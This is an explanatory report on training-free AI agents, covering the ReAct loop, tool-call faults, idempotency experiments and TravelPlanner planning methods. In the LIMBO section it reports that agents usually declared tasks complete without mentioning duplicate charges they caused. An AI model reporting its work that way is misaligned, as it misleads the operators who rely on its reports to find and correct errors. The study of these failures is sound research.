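# Training-free AI agents: planning, tool use, memory and self-reflection, and how errors compound across steps

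## What a training-free agent is and why long tasks are hard for it

A training-free AI agent is a language model placed inside ordinary software that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and criticise its own work. The builder does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training. The builder adds only text and code, such as instructions, descriptions of tools, storage for notes and a rule for when to stop. Companies use these agents to fix software, do research on the web and answer customers.

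Training-free agents struggle with long tasks because they act on their own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually affects only one answer. The most useful thing to know about an agent is therefore whether something catches and undoes a mistake in retrieval, action or self-checking before later steps build on it.

### From one call to an agent

A language model continues text. In a single call, software splits the input text (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as integers. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats until the output is complete and the call ends. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop.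 It can write a request for a web search, but it cannot run the search.

The software that runs it is the harness, sometimes called a scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and calls the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final message.

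Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines the term in one sentence, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." This report uses "agent" to mean the model and the harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses the word only for the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. The broader definition suits questions of reliability better because a failure can start in either the model or the harness, and how much each contributes to success remains unsettled.

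A step is one decision by the model, usually one tool call and its result. The result that comes back is an observation. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write a single step as a product of two probabilities:

π(z, a | h) = π(z | h) · π(a | h, z)

Given the history so far, h, the model first writes some reasoning, z, and then produces an action, a, based on both h and z. Every step therefore depends on everything in h, including any errors from earlier steps.

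The trajectory is the full record of one run, with every thought, action and observation in order, and it is distinct from the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked. That message is part of the trajectory, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A model's context is the text it can read during a call, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can use. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness resends the whole history at every step, and each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. Bolin explains that this is efficient because the provider can reuse earlier computation, but it also means that a false statement that enters the history at step 4 is still there, word for word, at step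 40, unless the harness shortens the history in between.

### Planning, tools, memory and self-reflection

A user might want help with a small task, such as booking a table for six on Friday evening, near the station, for at most £30 a head, at a restaurant where a guest with a nut allergy can eat, and sending everyone the details. A language model on its own can write a convincing reply that names a restaurant, but it can't check whether the restaurant has a free table. Builders add four things to the model so that it can handle tasks like this.

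**Planning** means breaking the goal into smaller steps, such as drawing up a shortlist, checking menus and prices, reserving a table and writing to the guests. The model can do this before it acts or while it acts. The plan may be a paragraph in the prompt or a separate list that the model updates through a tool, as in Codex. A plan written before the first search can rest on a guess, such as that the nearest restaurant is open on Fridays.

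**Tools** are functions that the harness can run on request, such as a web search, a calendar or the restaurant's booking form. They provide facts that weren't in the model's training data and let the model change things in the world. They can also bring in wrong or outdated information, such as last year's menu.

**Memory** is information stored outside the current prompt and added back to it when it seems relevant. If the agent saved a note about the nut allergy after an earlier dinner, the host doesn't have to mention it again. But if the note names the wrong guest, the agent will carry that mistake into its plans for every future dinner.

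**Self-reflection** means the harness prompts the model to review its own work and includes the criticism in the next call. Before reserving a table, the agent might recheck the price, the distance and the allergy. The review is only as good as the information it draws on. A reply from the restaurant would add new information, which the agent can't get by rereading its own notes.

### What "training-free" does and does not mean

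An in-context method changes what a model does through the text it reads. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*, describe the basic case. The prompt contains an instruction and a few worked examples, and the model follows the pattern without any change to its parameters. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to whole agents, using "in-context reasoning" for any arrangement of prompts, search and tool calls that leaves the parameters frozen. They contrast it with post-training, in which developers use reinforcement learning or further training on examples to build a behaviour into the parameters.

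A builder can rewrite and deploy a prompt within hours, whereas changing a behaviour in the weights takes another training run. But a correction made in context works only while it stays there. Suppose the agent learns halfway through a run that the booking site lists times in a different time zone. Unless the harness saves that knowledge, it is lost when the run ends, and the agent will make the same mistake on the next run.

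"Training-free" means that the builder of the agent does no further training. The model inside has already been trained, and current models are trained to reason and call tools as well as to produce text. In the first systems of this kind, planning and tool use came almost entirely from prompts and scripts around a model that had learned only to produce text. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces how developers then trained these abilities into the model itself. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length, and DeepSeek got similar behaviour in R1 by rewarding little more than correct final results. OpenAI's o3 learned when to call tools in the middle of its reasoning, and Moonshot trained K2 on large numbers of synthetic tool-use trajectories.

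A prompt that got a 2022 model to alternate between thinking and searching may add little to a model that learned to do so in training. An experiment on the older model measured the prompt and the model together, so its results may not hold for newer models.

### Long tasks, long contexts and lasting memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory", which people often use interchangeably, by what each term describes. A task's horizon is the number of decisions it takes to get from start to finish, whoever attempts it. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take in during one call. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information available now will still be available some steps or sessions later.

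Long tasks, large context windows and lasting memory can each occur without the others. An agent with a small context window can work through a thousand-step task if the harness keeps replacing old history with a summary, which is called compaction. However, the summary may leave out something a later step needs, such as an allergy. A model with a very large window may start every session with no memory of earlier ones. A system that stores a host's favourite restaurants has lasting memory even if it never does a task longer than a two-step lookup.

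A bigger context window therefore doesn't guarantee success on a longer task. It lets the agent keep more of its history, including its errors. Models also rely less on information in the middle of a long context than on information near either end, according to evidence cited by Chen and colleagues.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a task takes N steps and succeeds only if every step is correct. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability p^N.

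With p = 0.99, an agent makes one error in a hundred steps on average. The dinner booking might take twelve steps, and 0.99^12 is about 0.89, so roughly one booking in nine goes wrong. The chance of finishing without an error is 50.5% at 68 steps and falls below one half at 69.

| Per-step success rate p | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Chance falls below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
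| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

When the error rate per step is small, the number of steps at which an agent's chance of success falls to 50% is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer. A model that gets 99% of steps right reaches that point after about 69 steps and is very unlikely to finish a thousand-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it would move that point to about 690 steps.

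The best-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), he applied it to individual tokens. If e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that models that produce one token after another "are doomed" and could not be fixed without a major redesign.

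### Two assumptions behind the formula

The algebra is right. Whether it describes a working agent depends on two assumptions.

One assumption is that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". It is doubtful for agents because each step takes the earlier ones as input. If an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely, long runs will do worse than the early error rate would predict. But dependence can also raise the success rate. Suppose an agent never errs on the easy half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so p^N predicts 37% success over 100 steps. The true figure is about 57%, because the errors are concentrated in the same runs.

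LeCun's formula also assumes that no error is ever repaired. But an agent that opens the wrong restaurant's page, sees that the address is in another city and goes back to its search has lost only one step. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which the agent is either on track or off track. At each step, an on-track agent goes off track with probability e, and an off-track agent returns with probability r. After many steps, the chance of being on track settles at r / (r + e) instead of shrinking towards zero. With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is about 95%, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. With r at 1% it is one half, and with r at zero the model reduces to LeCun's formula.

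So r matters a lot, and it depends on whether anything can reveal the error. Miranda's example is a proof checker, which rejects an invalid line at once and lets the system try again. Ordinary tasks have fewer such checks. The booking form will reject a date in the past, but nothing in the loop will detect that the agent has misread the allergy information. Some errors, such as a mistaken message already sent to five guests, also can't be undone once someone notices them.

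Success rates give a rough idea of how far LeCun's version is from current practice. At a fatal error rate of 0.1% per token, a trajectory of 10,000 tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Coding agents regularly produce longer trajectories, and Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults graded by running the project's tests, rose from 40% to above 80% within a year. Either fatal errors are far rarer than 0.1%, nearer one in 45,000 tokens, or the agents repair many of their mistakes. We can't tell which from success rates alone. If errors are rare, the way to handle longer tasks is to use a more accurate model. If agents succeed by repairing errors, the checks in the harness matter as much as the model's accuracy, and an agent may fail badly on a task that offers no checks.

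Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", a baseline for comparing real agents rather than a confirmed law. The cases that follow test both assumptions: whether the error rate stays constant as a run gets longer, which some of the evidence contradicts, and how often agents find and undo their mistakes.

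## ReAct: reasoning, tool calls and what happens when a tool misleads

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", prompts a language model to alternate written reasoning with tool calls. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google, introduced the method, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) still describes its loop as the one underlying most agents. The 2022 paper includes an early count of how often a failed search derailed an agent. Experiments from 2026 also test what happens when tools return false results and when actions take effect without a confirmation.

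### The loop

In 2022 researchers usually prompted a model either to reason or to act. A chain-of-thought prompt made the model write out its reasoning before answering, but the model could use only what it had learned in training. An action-only prompt let it search or click without writing any reasoning in between. Yao and colleagues combined the two in ReAct by expanding the agent's choices at each step from A, the set of actions the tools can carry out, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. They call a text from L a thought. A thought adds to the context that later steps can use, but it changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation.

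For question answering the loop looks like this:

```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to 7 times:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = run(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return no answer
```

The tool was a deliberately weak interface to Wikipedia with two actions. search[name] returned the first five sentences of the page with that name, or a list of similar titles if the page didn't exist. lookup[text] returned the page's next sentence containing the text. Since a new thought follows every observation, the agent can change its approach at each step, unlike an agent that plans the whole task before acting.

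### A trace with two unhelpful searches

Yao and colleagues reproduce a run on the question of which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. A shortened version follows.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for both games and compare them | search[San Marco] | The opening of an article about a district of Venice |
| 2 | San Marco is a district of Venice; About Time is next | search[About Time] | No page with that exact title |
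| 3 | The film About Time dates from 2013, which makes San Marco the older of the two | finish[San Marco] | End of run |

The search in step 1 returned a real page with the right name, but it was about the part of Venice rather than the board game. In its next thought, the model repeats the irrelevant fact and moves on to the other game. A search for "San Marco (board game)" might have fixed the error. By step 3, the model is comparing a film with a part of Venice, and its context contains no date for either game.

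The answer was still correct, so the benchmark counted the run as a success. When only final answers are scored, this run gets the same score as one that found both dates.

One of the worked examples in the prompt shows a better response to a poor result. A search for "High Plains" returns a note that the name covers two regions, and the next search adds "(United States)" and finds the right page. The article about Venice contained no such sign that it was the wrong page.

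### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues ran most of their tests on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged. They used four benchmarks:

- HotpotQA has questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.
- FEVER has claims to mark as supported, refuted or lacking evidence.
- ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it on a worktop.
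- WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products.

The prompts held between one and six worked examples. For the action-only baseline, the researchers deleted the thoughts from the same examples.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Actions without thoughts | Another baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 27.4% | 25.7% | 29.4%, chain of thought |
| FEVER (accuracy) | 60.9% | 58.9% | 56.3%, chain of thought |
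| ALFWorld (success, best prompt or run) | 71% | 45% | 37%, agent trained on 100,000 expert runs per task type |
| WebShop (success) | 40.0% | 30.1% | 29.1%, agent trained on 1,012 human runs |

These scores are out of date, and even in 2022 they were lower than those of systems trained specifically for HotpotQA and FEVER (67.5% and 89.5%) and of human experts on WebShop (59.6%). The HotpotQA result is still interesting because the model scored slightly lower with access to Wikipedia than when reasoning from memory. Its best score there, 35.1%, came from combining the two methods. If ReAct produced no answer within seven steps, the harness sampled 21 chains of thought and took the most common answer.

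Thoughts helped most in the game and the shop, where the agent had to keep track of a goal over many actions. In one ALFWorld run without thoughts, the agent picked up a knife and tried to clean it before walking to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens." The agent then kept going back to the same few worktops and trying the same actions until the run ended. With thoughts, the agent wrote that it had the knife and had to go to the sink next.

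ReAct's success rate on ALFWorld also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt, ranging from 48% to 71% across six sets. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the examples fully explain the gains. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained, and even substituting synonyms could lower it. The action-only baseline is some evidence against this, since it used the same examples and did much worse. The dispute matters less for current agents, whose models are trained to reason between tool calls.

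### How the runs failed

To see why ReAct trailed on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read about 50 failed runs of each method and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure on HotpotQA | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

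Access to Wikipedia almost eliminated the model's main problem, making things up, but introduced a new one, uninformative searches. None of the sampled failures with Wikipedia came from invented information, although 6% of the correct runs contained some, including the one about San Marco. Uninformative searches account for a third of ReAct's failures, excluding answers that were right but worded differently. According to Yao and colleagues, these searches derailed the model's reasoning and made it hard to recover.

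Much the same is true of the loops, in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Allowing more than seven steps brought no improvement, and fewer than 1% of the correct answers took all seven. In the on-track and off-track model, the rate of return r was low, meaning that a run that went off track seldom got back on. The sample is small, though, and comes from a model that had no training in tool use.

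### How tool calls work now

In 2022 the harness had to find an action such as search[San Marco] in the model's free text. Now the harness gives the model a description of each tool, called a schema, with its name, its purpose, and the name and type of every argument. The model returns a structured call, usually in JSON, a standard text format for data:

```
{"tool": "reserve_table",
 "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-11", "time": "19:30", "guests": 6}}
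```

The harness checks the call against the schema before running it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the execution of a call as

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

where d is the tool, u the arguments and s the state of the outside world before the call. The call produces feedback, f, and a new state, s′. The agent reads only f. If the feedback doesn't match the state, the agent has to discover the mismatch some other way, or carry on in error.

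An agent with access to thousands of tools can't fit every schema into its context. Xu and colleagues describe harnesses that search the tool descriptions and load only the relevant tools, so a poorly described tool may never reach the model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, lets different harnesses use the same tools. A service's operator runs an MCP server, and the harness sends it a "tools/list" request to get the tools' schemas and a "tools/call" request to run a tool. The server can also label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect). Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that these labels are only advisory, so a tool marked idempotent may still charge a customer twice.

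Some harnesses let the model write a short program instead of making one tool call at a time. An agent checking twelve restaurants could write a loop that queries each one and prints only those with a free table. This replaces twelve steps with one and keeps irrelevant replies out of the context. But the model doesn't see the intermediate results, so if one query returns last week's availability, the program may drop a suitable restaurant with no sign of it in the output.

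### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

A tool call can go wrong before the harness runs it, because the model may pick an unsuitable tool or invent one that doesn't exist. Albayaydh and colleagues, who reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, report that models choose a single tool well but do worse when a task requires them to track state over several turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. An invented tool name does little harm because the harness can reject it at once, but a call to a real, unsuitable tool returns an ordinary result.

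A schema check likewise catches only some errors in a tool call's arguments. It rejects a missing date or a word where a number should be, but it accepts a table for five when the user asked for six. Users also leave out details. Albayaydh and colleagues cite experiments in which models missing a required argument tended to make up a plausible value when they should have asked the user. If the user forgets to mention the time, the agent may book 19:30, and the restaurant will confirm the booking.

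### Explicit errors and plausible falsehoods

The next two kinds of failure happen inside the tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares them directly on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling with simulated services such as file storage, share trading and travel booking. Kraishan's software injected at most one fault into each run, and the tools worked normally afterwards.

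Three of the four faults gave an explicit error: a timeout, a renamed parameter, or a tool that was no longer available. The fourth returned a correctly formatted result with wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one entry missing. Six models produced 1,920 trials. A separate model read each tool result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether a fault had occurred, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human reader in 86% of a sample.

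Agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials and plausible wrong values in 59%. They flagged the three explicit errors at rates within one percentage point of each other, although these errors call for quite different responses. Agents also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so 59% overstates how many wrong values they caught. If we roughly assume that they raised false alarms at the same rate in the corrupted runs, they detected about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors.

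An agent can recognise an error message from its wording alone, but to spot a false value it has to compare the value with something else, such as a fuel reading with the size of the tank. Two obvious remedies didn't help. When Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, detection of false values went from 60.6% to 59.6%, though the test covered only two versions of one model. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults nine points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action ten points more often but recovered no more often.

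The effect on the final outcome was harder to measure. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time, an inconsistency that τ-bench measures directly. After a false value, the figure was 60%, which is not clearly different. But Kraishan compared only the final state of the services, so the comparison would miss an agent that misinformed the user by passing on a false account balance without changing the database.

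The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Qwen3, all smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. The rates may have improved since, but a larger model still gets no error message to react to.

### A reply that never arrives

Suppose the agent reserves a table, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. In the notation above, s′ contains a reservation, while f is a timeout. The agent would have received the same timeout if the request had never reached the restaurant, so trying again may book a second table, and not trying again may leave the host without one.

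Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure how agents handle this. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and a ledger that the agent can't see records every action that takes effect. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, instructing the agents to do everything exactly once.

In the simplest case, a write (an action that changes something) took effect and only the reply was lost. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes. They checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

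Checking whether a write had gone through failed when the request was delayed and took effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it. The strong models checked, found nothing, tried again, and produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes, and the models saw no error that would have prompted them to check.

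Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. An agent that always completes the task when the original request is lost must resend the request at some moment. If the original is instead delayed until after that moment, everything the agent can observe before resending is the same as if it had been lost. The agent therefore resends at the same time, and both requests take effect.

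Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

With some services that gave agents no way to check a write, duplicates occurred in 13% of episodes, compared with about 30% for similar writes that agents could look up. The rate was lower because agents usually asked a human operator instead of trusting an out-of-date reading.

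### What idempotency keys changed

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. The agent can then repeat the request with the same key until it gets an answer, without knowing what happened to earlier attempts. Payment companies have used such keys for years.

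In LIMBO's standard version, eleven kinds of write needed a key, but only two accepted one. Li then changed all the services to accept keys and left everything else the same. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without any further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| What happened to the write | Duplicates, few services accept keys | Duplicates, all services accept keys |
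|---|---|---|
| Took effect, reply timed out | 9% | 4% |
| Took effect, server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Took effect after a delay | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

These figures pool four models, one of them fairly weak. Almost all the remaining duplicates after a delay came from agents that sent the first request without a key. A few agents wrote a new key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that agents are prone to this because a model generates the request afresh, whereas conventional software resends a stored one. The wording may therefore change, and a key derived from the original may no longer match. The harness can prevent this by assigning one key to each intended action and attaching it to every attempt.

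In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They ran each of twelve workflows twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault, to separate the ability to do a task from the ability to recover. In the main experiment, the fault was a lost reply after the action had taken effect. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal runs. When the fault occurred, they completed only 47% of the tasks they could normally do without duplicating an action. A simple rule of retrying after any error caused duplicates in 53% of trials.

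Sending keys reduced duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services acted on them. With two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the recovery rate was 33% when only some services supported keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service support them, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

The simple retry rule did even worse with Gemini 3.8 Flash, producing duplicates in 66% of trials. In LIMBO the same model duplicated far fewer writes after a lost reply, probably because it could check before retrying, whereas UndoBench's rule resends after any error. When Li added automatic retries beneath the model, the share of episodes with exactly one action fell from 72% to 50%, because the software had already repeated the write before anything reached the model. Three commercial harnesses and a bare loop all had duplicate rates between 26% and 30%, so the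 harness otherwise made little difference.

Keys don't repair an operation that stops halfway. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows partway through a multi-part change, such as a database update that had created only some of its tables. Retrying recovered none of them, with or without keys. Checking the state first recovered one, a cloud deployment, because the agent could see which part already existed and continue from there. In the others, the check missed the half-finished state or the agent had no permitted way to clean it up.

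Agents seldom reported the duplicates they had caused. In 90% of the LIMBO episodes with a duplicate, the agent's final report listed the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. To find the second charge, an operator has to check the billing system's records.

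## TravelPlanner: planning under many constraints

An agent can run every search correctly and still produce a plan whose parts don't fit together. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests that tests for this. GPT-4 satisfied 0.6% of them in 2024. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 satisfy more than 90%, mostly because their builders added software that checks draft plans and sends back a list of faults.

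### One request and its scoring

One request is for a five-day trip for seven people from Omaha to two cities in Colorado, with a budget of $35,300 and accommodation that allows pets. The agent has a notebook for saving what it finds and six tools for searching cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. The tools search a fixed database of nearly four million records. The agent must return a day-by-day itinerary within 30 steps, naming every flight, room, restaurant and attraction.

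Scripts then check the itinerary against two sets of constraints. The hard constraints come from the request and can cover the budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and transport. The eight commonsense constraints are not stated in the request. For example, the traveller shouldn't eat at the same restaurant twice, must stay the minimum number of nights a room requires, and can't use a flight that isn't in the database. Some pairs of cities also have no flight on the day of travel, and the agent can discover this only by searching. The final pass rate is the share of requests for which the plan passes every check.

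Xie and colleagues also ran an easier version, called sole-planning, in which the harness supplies all the necessary information and the agent only has to write the plan. In the full, two-stage version, the agent has to search for that information first.

Errors compound across constraints much as they do across steps. When GPT-4-Turbo had all the information, it passed 80.4% of the individual commonsense checks on the validation set, but only 17.2% of its plans passed all eight. If each check had an independent 80.4% chance of passing, about 17% of plans (0.804^8) would pass all eight. The close match is partly luck, since the model passed some checks far more often than others.

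### How reasonable choices break a budget

Suppose a solo traveller wants to spend three days in another city for at most $800. The prices below are invented, but the budget is tight, as it is in TravelPlanner, where Xie and colleagues reset each budget using the cost of a plan that a person had made.

| Choice | Why it looks reasonable | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight | $20 above the cheapest, at a better hour | $190 | $190 |
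| Room, two nights at $140 | Mid-priced and well reviewed | $280 | $470 |
| Seven meals at $25 | Average for the city | $175 | $645 |
| Return flight | The cheapest that day | $185 | $830 |

Every price is correct, no search returned an error, and the plan was within budget until the last row. But there is no cheaper flight, so the agent can't get back under budget by changing the last row and has to choose a different room instead. A $120 room would bring the total down to $790. The cheapest room, at $95, isn't an option because its owner requires three nights.

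GPT-4-Turbo often made this kind of mistake. In the two-stage version, it delivered a plan for 93% of the test requests, but at most about one plan in ten kept to the budget, and only 0.6% passed every check. It therefore usually failed by producing a complete itinerary with no sign that anything was wrong. Even with all the information supplied, its pass rate was only 4.4%.

A simple program that always bought the cheapest option didn't work either. It met all the hard constraints for 32% of test requests, more than GPT-4-Turbo did in either version. But none of its plans passed all the commonsense checks, probably because it chose the same cheap restaurant for every meal.

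### Planning step by step

In the ReAct loop, the agent plans one action at a time. In the example, it makes the error when it chooses the room, and it can detect the error only if it adds up the costs in a later thought and reserves enough for the flight home.

Some early agents repeated an action even after a tool's output suggested it was wrong. Xie and colleagues describe runs in which GPT-4-Turbo searched for flights on the wrong dates, got empty results, and repeated the same search until the harness ended the run. Such loops still occurred in *GroupTravelBench* (2026), where two of eight models, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max, ended 13% to 27% of their runs in repeated tool calls.

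Adding up the costs isn't a reliable check if the model does the arithmetic itself. *TravelEval* (2026) includes a plan whose stated total was 2,930 yuan, just inside a budget of 3,000, but whose items added up to 5,420.

A newer model alone doesn't solve the problem. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a final pass rate of 7.2% for ReAct on TravelPlanner with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small 2026 model.

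### Planning first and executing afterwards

Plan-and-Solve, a 2023 prompting method, instructs the model to write a plan for the whole problem and then carry it out step by step. This can help the model account for later requirements, such as the flight home, from the start. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, it scored 13.3% with the same small model.

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", separates the two phases completely. The model writes all the tool calls at once and uses placeholders for results it doesn't have yet:

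```
#E1 = FlightSearch[Seattle, Denver, 2022-03-11]
#E2 = AccommodationSearch[Denver]
#E3 = RestaurantSearch[Denver]
#E4 = FlightSearch[Denver, Seattle, 2022-03-13]
answer = model(request, #E1, #E2, #E3, #E4)
```

Ordinary software runs the calls and fills in the placeholders, and a final call to the model writes the itinerary. This saves tokens because the model doesn't reread the history at every step. But the plan relies on guesses made before the first search, and the basic method has no step for replacing it. If no flight leaves Denver on 13 March, #E4 comes back empty, and no call in the plan looks up the driving distance instead. The model may notice the gap when it writes the itinerary, but it can't run another search.

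A harness can detect a stale plan if the plan states what should be true after each step. In Jeong and colleagues' system, the model writes a chain of conditions, such as "a room for both nights is chosen and at least $360 is left". It acts to make the next condition true, then checks the observation against it. If the check fails, the model tries another action, and after several failures it rewrites the rest of the plan. This raised the final pass rate to 61.7% with the same small model. Part of the gain came from the software, which had already removed options that broke the budget or other constraints.

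The check is a model call, so it can be wrong. On HotpotQA, the question-answering benchmark from the ReAct experiments, the system's judgement that it had reached the goal agreed with a correct final answer 79% of the time. On MuSiQue, which needs longer chains of facts, the figure was 60%.

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to do something similar, so their method isn't training-free. The models' plans alternate actions with predicted states, and at each turn the model decides whether to keep the plan, replace it or act without one. Reinforcement learning made the plans reach 22.8% further ahead, while the share of turns in which the model planned rose by only two percentage points.

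### Searching over alternatives

Tree of Thoughts explores several lines of choices, whereas ReAct and ReWOO each follow one. The model proposes a few next steps for each partial plan, an evaluator (usually the same model with a different prompt) scores the resulting plans, and the harness extends the best few. The harness can return to an earlier branch if the current one fails.

LATS, or Language Agent Tree Search, also uses results from the environment. It extends a branch, follows it to an outcome, and uses the outcome to update the scores of all the steps that led there. To choose the next branch, it picks the child with the highest value of

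V + w √(ln N_parent / N_child)

where V is the branch's average score so far, each N counts visits, and w sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short criticism for later attempts to use.

Search can undo the bad choice of room, but only if the evaluator scores that choice poorly. If one branch contains the $140 room and another the $120 room, an evaluator that rewards good reviews may discard the $120 branch, and every plan built on the $140 room will then exceed the budget. More search doesn't help once the evaluator has discarded the only workable branch. Search also requires reversible steps, so it suits draft itineraries better than paid bookings.

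On TravelPlanner, search with the model as its own evaluator did no better than a single attempt. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a final pass rate of 3.9% for Tree of Thoughts, for LATS, and for a single attempt with one worked example in the prompt. Xie and colleagues had left Tree of Thoughts out of their tests because they expected the search to cost too much.

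### Proposing plans to an outside verifier

In LLM-Modulo, the model writes a complete plan and separate programs, called critics, check it, first for format and then for each constraint. If any critic finds a problem, the harness combines all the reported problems with the request and the failed plan in a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every check or the attempts run out.

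In the example, a budget critic would report that the plan costs $830, over the $800 limit. The model can still make the error, but the critic would detect it before the plan left the loop. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) used the benchmark's own scripts as critics and allowed ten rounds in the sole-planning version. GPT-4o's final pass rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.4% to 25%. The loop found no valid plan for the other requests, about three-quarters of the total, but the harness could report that instead of returning a bad plan.

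The guarantee covers only what the critics check. Without a critic for minimum stays, the plan with the $95 room would pass. A missing critic is harder to add when nobody has stated the rule. If someone can state it, adding the critic can be easy, since Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write working critics with only minor corrections.

### How scores passed 90%

The highest TravelPlanner scores come from combining broad search with a reliable verifier. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mind Evolution, in which the model drafts a population of itineraries and a program scores each one and describes its faults in words. The model then acts first as a critic, analysing the faults, and then as an author, rewriting the draft and sometimes combining up to five earlier ones. Better drafts are more likely to be reused in the next generation.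 The search stops when a plan passes every check or after about 800 drafts.

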